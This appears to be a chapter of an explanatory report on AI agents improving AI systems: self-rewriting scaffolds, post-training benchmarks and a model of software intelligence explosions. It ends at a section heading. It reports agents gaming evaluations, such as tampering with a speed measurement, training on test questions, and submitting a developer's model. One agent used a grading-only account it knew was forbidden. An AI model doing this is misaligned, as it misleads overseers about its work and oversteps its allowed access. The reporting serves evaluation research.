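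A better prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's result from 2.25 to 8.61, mostly because 11 of its 12 runs produced a valid server, up from 5. The agent was instructed to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, record every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. GPT-5.4, which was already reliable, improved only from 5.08 to 5.51. Newer models may need less help of this kind, but the study includes none later than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

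Results also depend on which model the agent is speeding up. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model like K2 Thinking but much smaller, GPT-5.4 reached only 2.24, and 7 of its 12 runs failed. The benchmark uses a single GPU, so it doesn't test how well agents could serve a model as large as K2 Thinking, which needs many GPUs.

The accuracy check also has gaps. One server reported 118 million tokens per second because the agent had interfered with the measurement. It still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers against a required 121.6, and only the inspection for cheating caught it. Short multiple-choice questions are also a poor test for the losses that Lotfi and colleagues found in long reasoning, so an agent could pass with a quantized model that does noticeably worse on the problems people use reasoning models for.

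## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own scaffold

On InferenceBench, a better prompt nearly quadrupled the speed-up that Claude Opus 4.7 achieved. An agent's scaffold, including its prompts, is ordinary source code, so a coding agent can try to improve its own scaffold in the same way. This is the shortest loop in which AI improves AI, because no weights change and testing can start as soon as the new code is written.

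*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a well-known agent that rewrites its own scaffold. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove that a new tool will help a language model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on a benchmark instead. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, by analogy with evolution.

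### One iteration

The DGM starts with a single agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The program chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
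4. The program tests the new agent on 10 benchmark tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The best agents get a longer test of 200 tasks in total.
5. If the new agent works, the program adds it to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random, but weighted by the agent's score α (from 0 to 1) and the number n of working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

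An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. A childless agent that solves only 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so the program still picks it occasionally. A change that lowers the score at first can therefore still lead to a better agent later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents.

### Scores and cost

Starting from a deliberately minimal agent, the DGM raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50% after 80 iterations. This roughly matched OpenHands, an open-source agent written by people, which scored 51% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. The DGM's improvements to the agent included a tool for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and a rule to try again if the agent had changed only test files. It also made the agent write several solutions and have a model pick the best, which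 uses more inference.

On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller. We'd expect this when a search picks the highest scorer on a small set of tasks, because the winner is partly lucky or fits those tasks unusually well. The SWE-bench result may be inflated too, though probably less, since the best agents were tested on more tasks.

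The agents could also overfit more directly, because on SWE-bench o1 sees the hidden tests for the failed task when it proposes an improvement. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code by hand and found no sign that agents had memorized answers.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The system developed two agents at a time, and each pair took around eight hours. Most of the money went on evaluation. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and 51% of the new agents could still edit code, so those tests cost roughly $14,000 in total. On Polyglot, with the cheaper model o3-mini, testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $5. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores inspecting the scaffold's code instead of running benchmarks in the loop, but acknowledges that inspection can't establish how capable an agent is.

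### What self-modification and the archive add

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
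| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The search gained 30 points on SWE-bench with self-modification and 19 without it. Most of the gain therefore required only a fixed agent that proposes changes and a benchmark to select the good ones.

Both versions ran for the same number of iterations, but the one without self-modification cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full DGM. Its gains tapered off early, so a larger budget might not have closed the gap, but nobody tested this. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

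In the full DGM, 51% of agents worked, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote every change. This is more direct evidence that the agents got better at modifying themselves.

### Transfer to other models and tests

An improvement is more valuable if it also helps with other models and tasks. The DGM's results on this are mixed.

| Scaffold developed on | Tested on | Model | Before | After |
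|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The scaffold developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one developed on Polyglot itself, probably because better editing tools help with most programming. A scaffold developed only on Polyglot's Python tasks also worked well in other languages.

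The Polyglot scaffold hardly helped the two Claude models. Gains of little more than a point are weak evidence of generalization, though Zhang and colleagues cite them as support for it. The search that produced the scaffold used o3-mini, which scored less than half as much as either Claude model with the starting scaffold, so the search may have mostly fixed problems that the Claude models didn't have.

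### Meta-Harness: letting the proposer read everything

In the DGM, o1 sees the log of one failed task. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent that proposes changes much more information. This proposer, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, writes Python programs that control what a second, frozen model stores, looks up and sees in its prompt. It has access to a folder with the source code, scores and complete logs of every earlier candidate program. In the most demanding setting, it reads a median of 82 files before writing the next candidate. A typical run tests about 60 candidates in a few hours.

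The proposer produced much better candidates when it could read the full logs. In a text-classification experiment, the median candidate scored 34.6% when the proposer was given only code and scores, 34.9% when it was also given summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the full logs.

The final scaffolds usually beat the best existing ones, but often by little:

| Test | Best existing method | Meta-Harness |
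|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets used in the search | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Text classification, nine new datasets | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Olympiad mathematics with retrieved examples, average of five models | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% |

The classification scaffold kept a lead of about three points on datasets not used in the search, while using less context than its closest rival. This is good evidence of a real but modest improvement. The Terminal-Bench results are weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. With Haiku, the lead is about two tasks. With Opus, they could not reproduce the 81.8% from public code, and the next-best scaffold written by people scored 75.3%, one task behind theirs.

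Meta-Harness also isn't a closed loop. Claude Code writes scaffolds for another model but doesn't change itself, so better scaffolds don't improve the next search.

### Do the gains survive on new tasks?

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test whether such searches beat trying each task several times. They ran a similar method, Agentic Harness Engineering, for five rounds on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench and compared it with an unchanged scaffold given five attempts per task. The scores are averages across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

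| Method | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, initial scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Automatically improved scaffold | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Five attempts, best one selected | 72.3% | 82.0% |

The second column makes repeated attempts look better than they would be in practice, since users seldom have such tests. A good scaffold also has to be found only once, whereas five attempts take five times as much computation on every task. But this only helps if the scaffold works on new tasks. Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, used 10 to choose the best scaffold, and tested it on the other 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the search.

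A test of 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points, and five rounds are few compared with the DGM's 80 iterations. Still, *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a broader study of 11 models and three search methods, had similar results. In 21 settings with statistically significant gains on the tasks used for the search, overfitting or extra inference explained a large share of the improvement.

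Some gains carry over to new tasks. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 on 72 of them. Much of this gain probably came from the share of runs that delivered any result, which rose from 55% to 90%. As with the DGM's editing tools, the search fixed basic failures that had hidden what the model could do.

Wang and colleagues also found large gains on ARC-AGI-3's public games when the agent could rewrite its scaffold during play. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a fixed scaffold and 77.5% when it could add its own memory, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. In these tests the agent adapted to the game it was playing. That is a fair way to learn unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't produce a scaffold that works elsewhere.

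### What happens when the model improves

A complicated scaffold may add less to a better model but can still help it. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a scaffold developed with a Qwen model raised that model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%, and raised the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini had much less room to improve, and the scaffold still eliminated 59% of its failures, compared with 69% of Qwen's.

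A scaffold developed with one model can lower another model's score on some tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) moved a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall score rose by 3.8 points, but the score on one group of tasks where Sonnet had already done well fell by 10.5. The paper suggests that some of the added mechanisms may be unnecessary for a stronger model. By contrast, *TTHE* (2026) reports that a scaffold developed with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.5's score from 36% to 68%, though on the same batch of tasks used to search for the scaffold.

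Stronger models are also better at writing scaffolds. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the stronger model of each family gained more from modifying its own scaffold. GPT-5.6 Luna's changes lowered its score by 9 points. Its scaffold was deleting information the model needed, which made runs longer. Luna wrongly treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and made the scaffold delete even more.

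### Compounding or a plateau?

So far, the evidence fits a plateau better than compounding improvement. Gains compound only if each agent is better at improving agents than the last, by enough to make up for the easy improvements already having been made. *CoEvoBench* (2026) finds that the first new version usually captures most of the gain and that later rounds of feedback add comparatively little. Sakana AI, one of the groups behind the DGM, claims in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that such systems improve as they get more compute. The DGM kept improving for longer than the versions without self-modification or an archive, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would continue to improve beyond 80 iterations.

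They also assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that this isn't always true. Its system, a successor to the DGM, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, and reportedly gets better results than earlier methods with less computing time. Another successor, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), lets the agent rewrite the procedure that generates its improvements. In the DGM, people wrote that procedure and the agent couldn't change it. Both changes make the search more capable, but neither shows by itself that gains accelerate.

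*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests for compounding more directly. Its researchers had an agent produced by 50 steps of self-improvement run a new search, and compared it with the original human-written agent running a search from the same starting point. The improved agent's search approached its final score after about 20 steps, and the original's after about 40. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. Even if it holds up, a faster search doesn't imply a higher final score.

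The frozen model is the most likely cause of a lasting plateau. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues that a frozen model guarantees an eventual ceiling, but that new tools can make further changes possible before then. Progress could therefore stall and restart without any retraining. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it. In his existing tests of 30 agents from one model family, most of the agents failed on each of 23 tasks out of 55, so a majority vote would have failed on those tasks too.

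## PostTrainBench: AI agents that post-train other models

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code but doesn't change its language model's weights. Improving weights takes different work, such as finding training data, running jobs for hours on a GPU and working out why a trained model got worse. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this work without human help. The agents post-train other, much smaller models rather than themselves.

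In each run, an agent gets a base model, one target test, a single H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings, and nobody answers its questions. The four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The seven target tests cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school mathematics (GSM8K), science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), creative writing (ArenaHard), health advice (HealthBench) and function calling (BFCL), which means turning a request into a correctly formatted call to a program. Pairing every model with every test makes 28 runs.

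The agent may not train on the target test's data, change the evaluation program, or submit a model it didn't train from the given base. Another AI agent inspects the code after each run. If it finds a violation, the run receives the base model's original score.

Renting the GPU for all 28 runs costs up to about $840. Using the agents costs from under $35 for several OpenAI models to about $910 for the most expensive one, so a complete evaluation costs less than $2,000.

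### How the score weights hard tests

Rank and colleagues first average the results on each test over the four base models. They then give test i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (officialᵢ − baseᵢ)

and divide each weight by the sum of all seven. Here baseᵢ is the average score of the untouched base models, and officialᵢ is the average score of the versions that the models' own developers post-trained and released.

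The official versions raise the average on AIME from 1.7% to 29.2%, a gain of 27.5 points, and on function calling from 1.5% to 85.0%, a gain of 83.5 points. The formula gives more weight to tests on which professional teams gained less, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

Each test's weight multiplied by its gap is about 6.2 points. An agent that matches the official versions on any one test and makes no progress on the other six therefore scores 7.5 + 6.2 = 13.7. The overall score measures the share of the gap the agent closed, averaged over the seven tests, with 7.5 corresponding to none of it and 51.1 to all of it.

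The first gains can be easy even when the gap is small. GPQA is multiple-choice, so guessing would score 25%, but the base models score only 8.5% because many of their answers don't follow the required format. Learning only to pick one of the options would add 3.7 points to the overall score.

### One run, from 0% to 37.3%

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, in which a model has to complete short Python functions. The agent worked in Claude Code and went through these steps:

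1. It wrote a task list, checked the GPU and tried the base model on 20 problems. The model solved none.
2. It searched the web for a set of programming examples and wrote a program for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. It also added a filter to remove any example that contained one of more than 70 function names from the test.
3. It started two passes over 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the job was 38% complete and hit a time limit.
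4. With just under four hours left, it reduced the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass. This job finished.
5. The evaluation program then crashed. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs an extra configuration file, downloaded the file, and measured a score of 28.7%.
6. It trained again, with two passes over 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%.

The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model usage. At its actual speed, the first job would have taken 15 hours. A trial of a few minutes would have shown this, and skipping it was a planning mistake that used up more than half of the agent's time. The agent's recovery and its decision to filter out test problems were competent. But its methods were all standard, and its score of 37.3% is far below the official versions' HumanEval average of 71.5%.

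### The results of March 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in the paper's first version, at 23.2%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 21.6% and GPT-5.2 at 21.4%. The standard deviations over three sets of runs are around two points, so their order is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier, scored 9.9%.

| Test | Weight | Base models | Base models, few-shot | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
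|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted score | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The few-shot column is the most important one for interpreting the rest. The standard evaluation puts each question into a chat format that base models haven't learned, and it includes solved examples only for GSM8K. For the few-shot column, Rank and colleagues dropped the chat format and put solved examples before the question. This raised the weighted score from 7.5% to 18.1% without changing any model weights.

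So better prompts could have produced about two thirds of the best agent's gain, and the rest comes from function calling. Without the function-calling test, the few-shot models get 18.0 points and the models trained by Opus 4.6 get 17.5. In March 2026, the best agent's ten hours of training mostly elicited what the base models could already do, and did it about as well as a few examples in the prompt. (The trained model is still more convenient, because users don't have to include the examples with every question.) Rank and colleagues expected this. They thought agents would reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but that getting to 50% would probably take distillation, RL or new methods.

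Function calling suits such short training because the output has to match an exact format, a program can check it, and a few thousand examples cover most of what the model needs to learn. In the best cases, the agents beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's version, which had been specifically trained to use tools.

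But the official versions also have to chat, write, reason and refuse harmful requests, while the agent can give up all of those abilities to score well on one test. The agents' results were also unreliable. Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on function calling across the four base models. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, while the agents had ten, and this difference matters more for skills like competition mathematics than for learning a format.

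### Newer agents and other versions of the test

In the version of *PostTrainBench* accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the best agent's score rises to 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) lists more recent results from the benchmark's public releases. These results probably all belong to version 1.1, because *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same GPT-5.5 score and attributes it to that version. The last column converts each score into the average share of the gap closed.

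| Agent model | Scaffold | Score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9 | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 32.0 | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 31.7 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 28.6 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.2 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 22.0 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 19.0 | 26% |

Two of these agents also appear in the March paper, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 20.2. The scores of the base models and official versions haven't changed. The two sets of results therefore seem comparable enough to show large differences, but not differences of a point or two.

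GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the March agents is large, and better formatting can't explain it. Excluding function calling, its models score 29.2 points, against 18.0 for few-shot prompting. It also trained Qwen3-4B to 82.6% on HumanEval, a programming test, beating the 77.4% of Alibaba's official version. On AIME, however, its models average 7.5%, which closes only about a fifth of the gap between the base models and the official versions. In creative writing they close about a third of the gap.

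Scores from other versions of the benchmark belong to separate series. Version 1.2 has six target tests instead of seven. OpenAI uses a shorter variant, PostTrainBench-Lite, which Gao and colleagues describe from the GPT-5.6 system card. It has three base models, four tests and a limit of five hours, and its score for each pairing is

(trained − base) / (official − base), limited to between 0 and 1

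In Gao and colleagues' own runs, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 on the full benchmark and 53.0 on the shorter Lite benchmark (after multiplying by 100). The official versions would score 100 on the Lite scale, so the agent's 53.0 is not comparable with their 51.1 on the full benchmark and does not show that it overtook human developers.

### What the scaffold adds

Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* chart, which takes its data from the public leaderboard, records the scaffold for every score, which matters because the same agent model can score very differently in two scaffolds. In the March paper, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with many models. The OpenCode score is barely above that of the unmodified base models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.1% in Google's scaffold and 14.9% in OpenCode, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in Claude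 Code (17.1%) and OpenCode (17.3%). Each OpenCode figure comes from a single set of runs, so only the difference for Codex Max is clearly larger than chance.

METR had found little difference between commercial scaffolds and its own simple ones, but it tested different models on different tasks. Post-training may depend more on the scaffold because the agent has to keep track of long jobs, checkpoints and earlier results for up to ten hours.

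In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold for these chores. It gives the agent fixed procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. For example, the agent has to run a small trial before a full training job, which would have prevented the timeout in the Gemma run. With this scaffold, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 in Codex and from 19.7 to 23.4 in OpenCode. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained more, rising from 12.1 to 19.6.

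Yu and colleagues also removed one set of procedures at a time, testing only on Qwen3-4B. The complete scaffold scored 32.6 and plain Codex 26.7. Removing the evaluation procedures lowered the score to 24.0, and removing the training procedures lowered it to 20.2. An incomplete set could therefore be worse than none, probably because the remaining procedures depend on files and results that the missing ones would have produced. Without the evaluation procedures, 22.8% of the agent's evaluation commands failed, up from 7.6%.

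ANDES, another system, focuses on data. It gives the agent a tool that writes varied training examples and returns a report on them, which the agent uses to adjust the next batch. With GLM-4.7 it scored 33.4, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. In the March paper, GLM-4.7 had scored 7.5 in OpenCode, no better than the unmodified base models. The two GLM-4.7 scores come from different scaffolds and benchmark versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate what ANDES contributes, but a weak agent model can still score well if its tools are good enough.

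#### TrainExplorer

*TrainExplorer* starts from a different weakness. Agents usually settle on supervised fine-tuning early and then spend their time adjusting it. They also change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. The system divides the work between four copies of the same model:

- A planning agent looks through a library of more than 300 research papers and draws up a list of promising ways to collect data and train.
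- An idea agent picks an earlier experiment and proposes one change to it.
- A builder agent writes the code and runs the experiment, keeping everything else fixed.
- A critic agent compares the result with the earlier experiment and records what the change did.

TrainExplorer scored 39.0 with GLM-5.2, compared with 31.7 for the same model in plain Claude Code and 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An adaptation of Meta-Harness, which also learns from logs of earlier attempts, scored 32.9 with GLM-5.2. TrainExplorer also explored more widely than Claude Code, changing its training objective or data source in 37.5% of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5%.

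To find out which part of the system mattered, the paper removed the planning and the one-change-at-a-time rule separately, on the smallest base model.

| Version, training Qwen3-1.7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 33.0 |
| Without planning | 32.5 |
| Without the one-change rule | 34.2 |
| Complete TrainExplorer | 37.8 |

Each half alone is about as good as plain Claude Code, and only the combination is clearly better. That makes sense, because the agent needs both a good list of changes to try and a way to tell which ones worked, such as testing them one at a time. But these results are for one base model, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated searches, so a one-point difference could easily be chance.

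Function calling alone also accounts for 3.3 points of the 7.3-point headline gain. Plain Claude Code averaged 94% on this test with Qwen3-1.7B but only 31% to 35% with the other three base models. If each average covers three runs, as for the leading agents in March, one run at about 94% and two counted at the base model's score would produce the lower averages. Those two runs may have failed, or the judge may have caught a violation. TrainExplorer's lead on this test would then come from rarely having such runs, rather than from training better models. It still leads on the other six tests combined, which contribute the remaining 4.0 points.

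### Training the agent itself

A scaffold's instructions can also end up in the agent's weights. Gao and colleagues turned datasets from research papers into 281 practice tasks and had frontier models work on them with extra guidance, such as advice to study the mistakes of the model being trained before changing the training recipe. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked well and the model it trained improved, and fine-tuned two open-weight models on records of these sessions.

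The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 13.1 to 30.0 on version 1.1. The smaller one, with 9 billion, rose from 7.7, almost the same as the base models' score, to 16.5. Neither got the extra guidance during the test, but both used the AutoTrainess procedures and had datasets ready on disk, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the official ones. In the same setup, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8.

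This method distills the skill of post-training. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied it to a much stronger agent model, GLM-5.3. They collected 350 records of successful training projects, in which the agent had closed more than half of the gap to the official version. Even successful projects contain bad decisions, so they had GLM-5.3 rate every decision three times. They then left the messages linked to bad decisions in the model's context but did not train it to produce them.

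On six target tests, training GLM-5.3 to imitate the complete records raised its score from 36.6 to 45.6, and leaving out the bad decisions raised it to 48.2. More than three quarters of the gain came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on successful projects. The researchers ran these tests themselves, and nobody has independently repeated them. In both studies, people designed the procedure that improved the agent, and the agent then trained only small models.

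### Agents that break the rules

An agent can run the target test repeatedly and read the questions, so it can raise the score without improving the model. When Rank and colleagues extended their evaluation to more agents, they found 23 violations by five agents. Most involved training on the test questions, sometimes lightly disguised as new examples. One agent abandoned its own training and submitted the developer's finished model. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data with an OpenAI account provided only for grading. It had noted hours earlier that this was forbidden, but the instruction had probably dropped out of its context by then.

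A violation that the judge misses makes the score too high, while one that it catches lowers the score because the run is given the base model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 violations in 84 runs, including eight in its 12 HumanEval runs. If each violation was in a separate run, two thirds of its HumanEval runs received the base model's score. This could explain why Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, reached only 24.7% on HumanEval while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 42.4%. The benchmark partly measures whether agents follow rules, so an agent that stopped cheating might score higher without getting better at training models.

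The March paper's strongest result, 89% on function calling, comes from Codex Max, an agent that often broke the rules by using that test's evaluation questions. The questions are available online under the label "train", and the agent didn't recognize them as the evaluation questions. The judge presumably cleared the run that scored 89%, because otherwise its score would have been recorded as 6%. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored between 93% and 95% with all four base models, so an agent can very plausibly reach 89% without breaking the rules.

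Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break rules more often, because the best-performing agent also had the most violations. This is weak evidence of a trend, since the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had none.

Agents can benefit from luck even without breaking the rules. TrainExplorer submits whichever of its models scored highest on the target test during the search. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points, and a search that tries many models will find some with lucky scores. The paper partly corrects for this by evaluating the chosen model three more times, but it uses the same questions. The official evaluation also checks runs for rule violations, and the paper doesn't mention doing this for its own runs.

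### What ten hours on a small model leave out

Ten GPU-hours are about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL run. In the March paper, all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, and only the Claude models used any RL, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Relying mainly on supervised fine-tuning may well be the right choice with so little time, but it means that the benchmark hardly tests whether agents could manage a large RL project. The low AIME scores are consistent with the limited use of RL, since long RL runs have helped most in competition mathematics.

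More time would not necessarily improve results. Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because the agents often stopped in less than ten hours. Opus 4.5's results leveled off after about five hours. TrainExplorer, however, was still improving in the second half of its ten hours on the three tests for which the paper shows progress over time, so the limit seems to depend partly on how the agent organizes its work.

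Training larger models involves problems that don't arise on a single GPU, such as splitting the work across many machines and dealing with hardware failures. Mistakes also cost more. Opus 4.5 lost almost six hours to a training job that was far too long. On the 1,024 GPUs that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, at two dollars per GPU-hour, the same mistake would cost nearly $12,000. An agent that does well on PostTrainBench by trial and error can still be a poor choice for running a large cluster.

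With a single target, an agent also never has to find out which other abilities its training damaged. A test like this would have recorded R1-Zero's gain in mathematics but missed that it got worse at following instructions. Much of a developer's work is balancing dozens of abilities, including safe behavior, and deciding which to improve next. In PostTrainBench, the agent starts with that decision already made and with a program that measures success.

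## The feedback loop with and without retraining

On PostTrainBench, an agent gets ten hours to improve a small model, while pretraining a frontier model takes months. That difference could matter a great deal if AI systems did all AI research, because each improved system would help build the next. Tom Davidson, the lead author of the 2023 survey, estimates the effect in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough note. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

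The table shows how long one round of each kind of change takes, and how many rounds would fit into a year if a developer ran them back to back.

| Change | Example | Time | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold edit | The Darwin Gödel Machine writes and tests two new versions of itself | 8 hours | 1,100 |
| Quantization | An InferenceBench agent quantizes a 7-billion-parameter model and tunes its server | 2 hours | 4,400 |
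| Small fine-tune | Claude Opus 4.5 trains Gemma-3-4B on PostTrainBench | 9 hours 20 minutes | 940 |
| Large RL run | R1-Zero and Olmo 3.1 | 8 and 21 days | 44 and 17 |
| Full pretraining | Olmo 3, and a frontier model according to Davidson | 47 days and 3 months | 8 and 4 |

Writing new scaffold code takes minutes, so testing probably took up most of the eight hours in the first row. Large RL runs are now much closer to pretraining than to a small fine-tune. A developer that needs such a run for its next gain completes only a few times as many rounds as one that pretrains a new model each time.

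These times don't include the work of finding an idea worth trying. Davidson wrote in March 2025 that frontier models came out one to two years apart, although training one took only about three months. OpenAI has released models more often since then, but probably without pretraining a new base model for most of them.

### Why five doublings become six

Davidson examines a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems do all AI research and software progress accelerates without new hardware. "Software" means everything except hardware, from training algorithms to prompts. Software doubles when developers can get the same capability from half the compute.

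Two effects pull in opposite directions. Each doubling of software lets the same hardware do twice as much AI research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the balance with a single number, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of software takes

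2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.25, the next doubling needs 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74 times, as much research. Twice as many AI researchers finish it in 0.87 times the time, and after five such doublings the pace has doubled. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last and progress slows down.

Davidson's median estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

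The analysis so far assumes that AI researchers benefit from an improvement as soon as they find it. Suppose instead that a developer spends 12 months finding improvements and then 3 months training a model that uses them. After five doublings of software, finding improvements takes 6 months, but training still takes 3. The whole cycle falls from 15 months to 9, rather than halving to 7.5.

To halve the cycle, the developer also has to halve the length of the training run. It can do this with a sixth doubling of efficiency. Developers normally use a gain in efficiency to train a more capable model with the same compute, but here the developer uses it to train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings from five to six, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

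In general, if the pace of progress would double after every N doublings of software without retraining, it takes N + 1 doublings with retraining. In an extreme scenario where the pace would double with every doubling of software, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings, so the fastest scenarios slow down most.

Shortening a run also has practical limits. Davidson assumes that developers can spread the work over enough chips, and acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't. Spreading the work may be harder in RL than in pretraining. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 steps of about 69 seconds each, and in each step the model had to write its answers before training could continue. Adding GPUs lets a model write more answers at once, but doesn't make one long answer finish much sooner. Speeding up the writing of each answer, for example with 4-bit weights,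 would help more.

### Five months or sixteen

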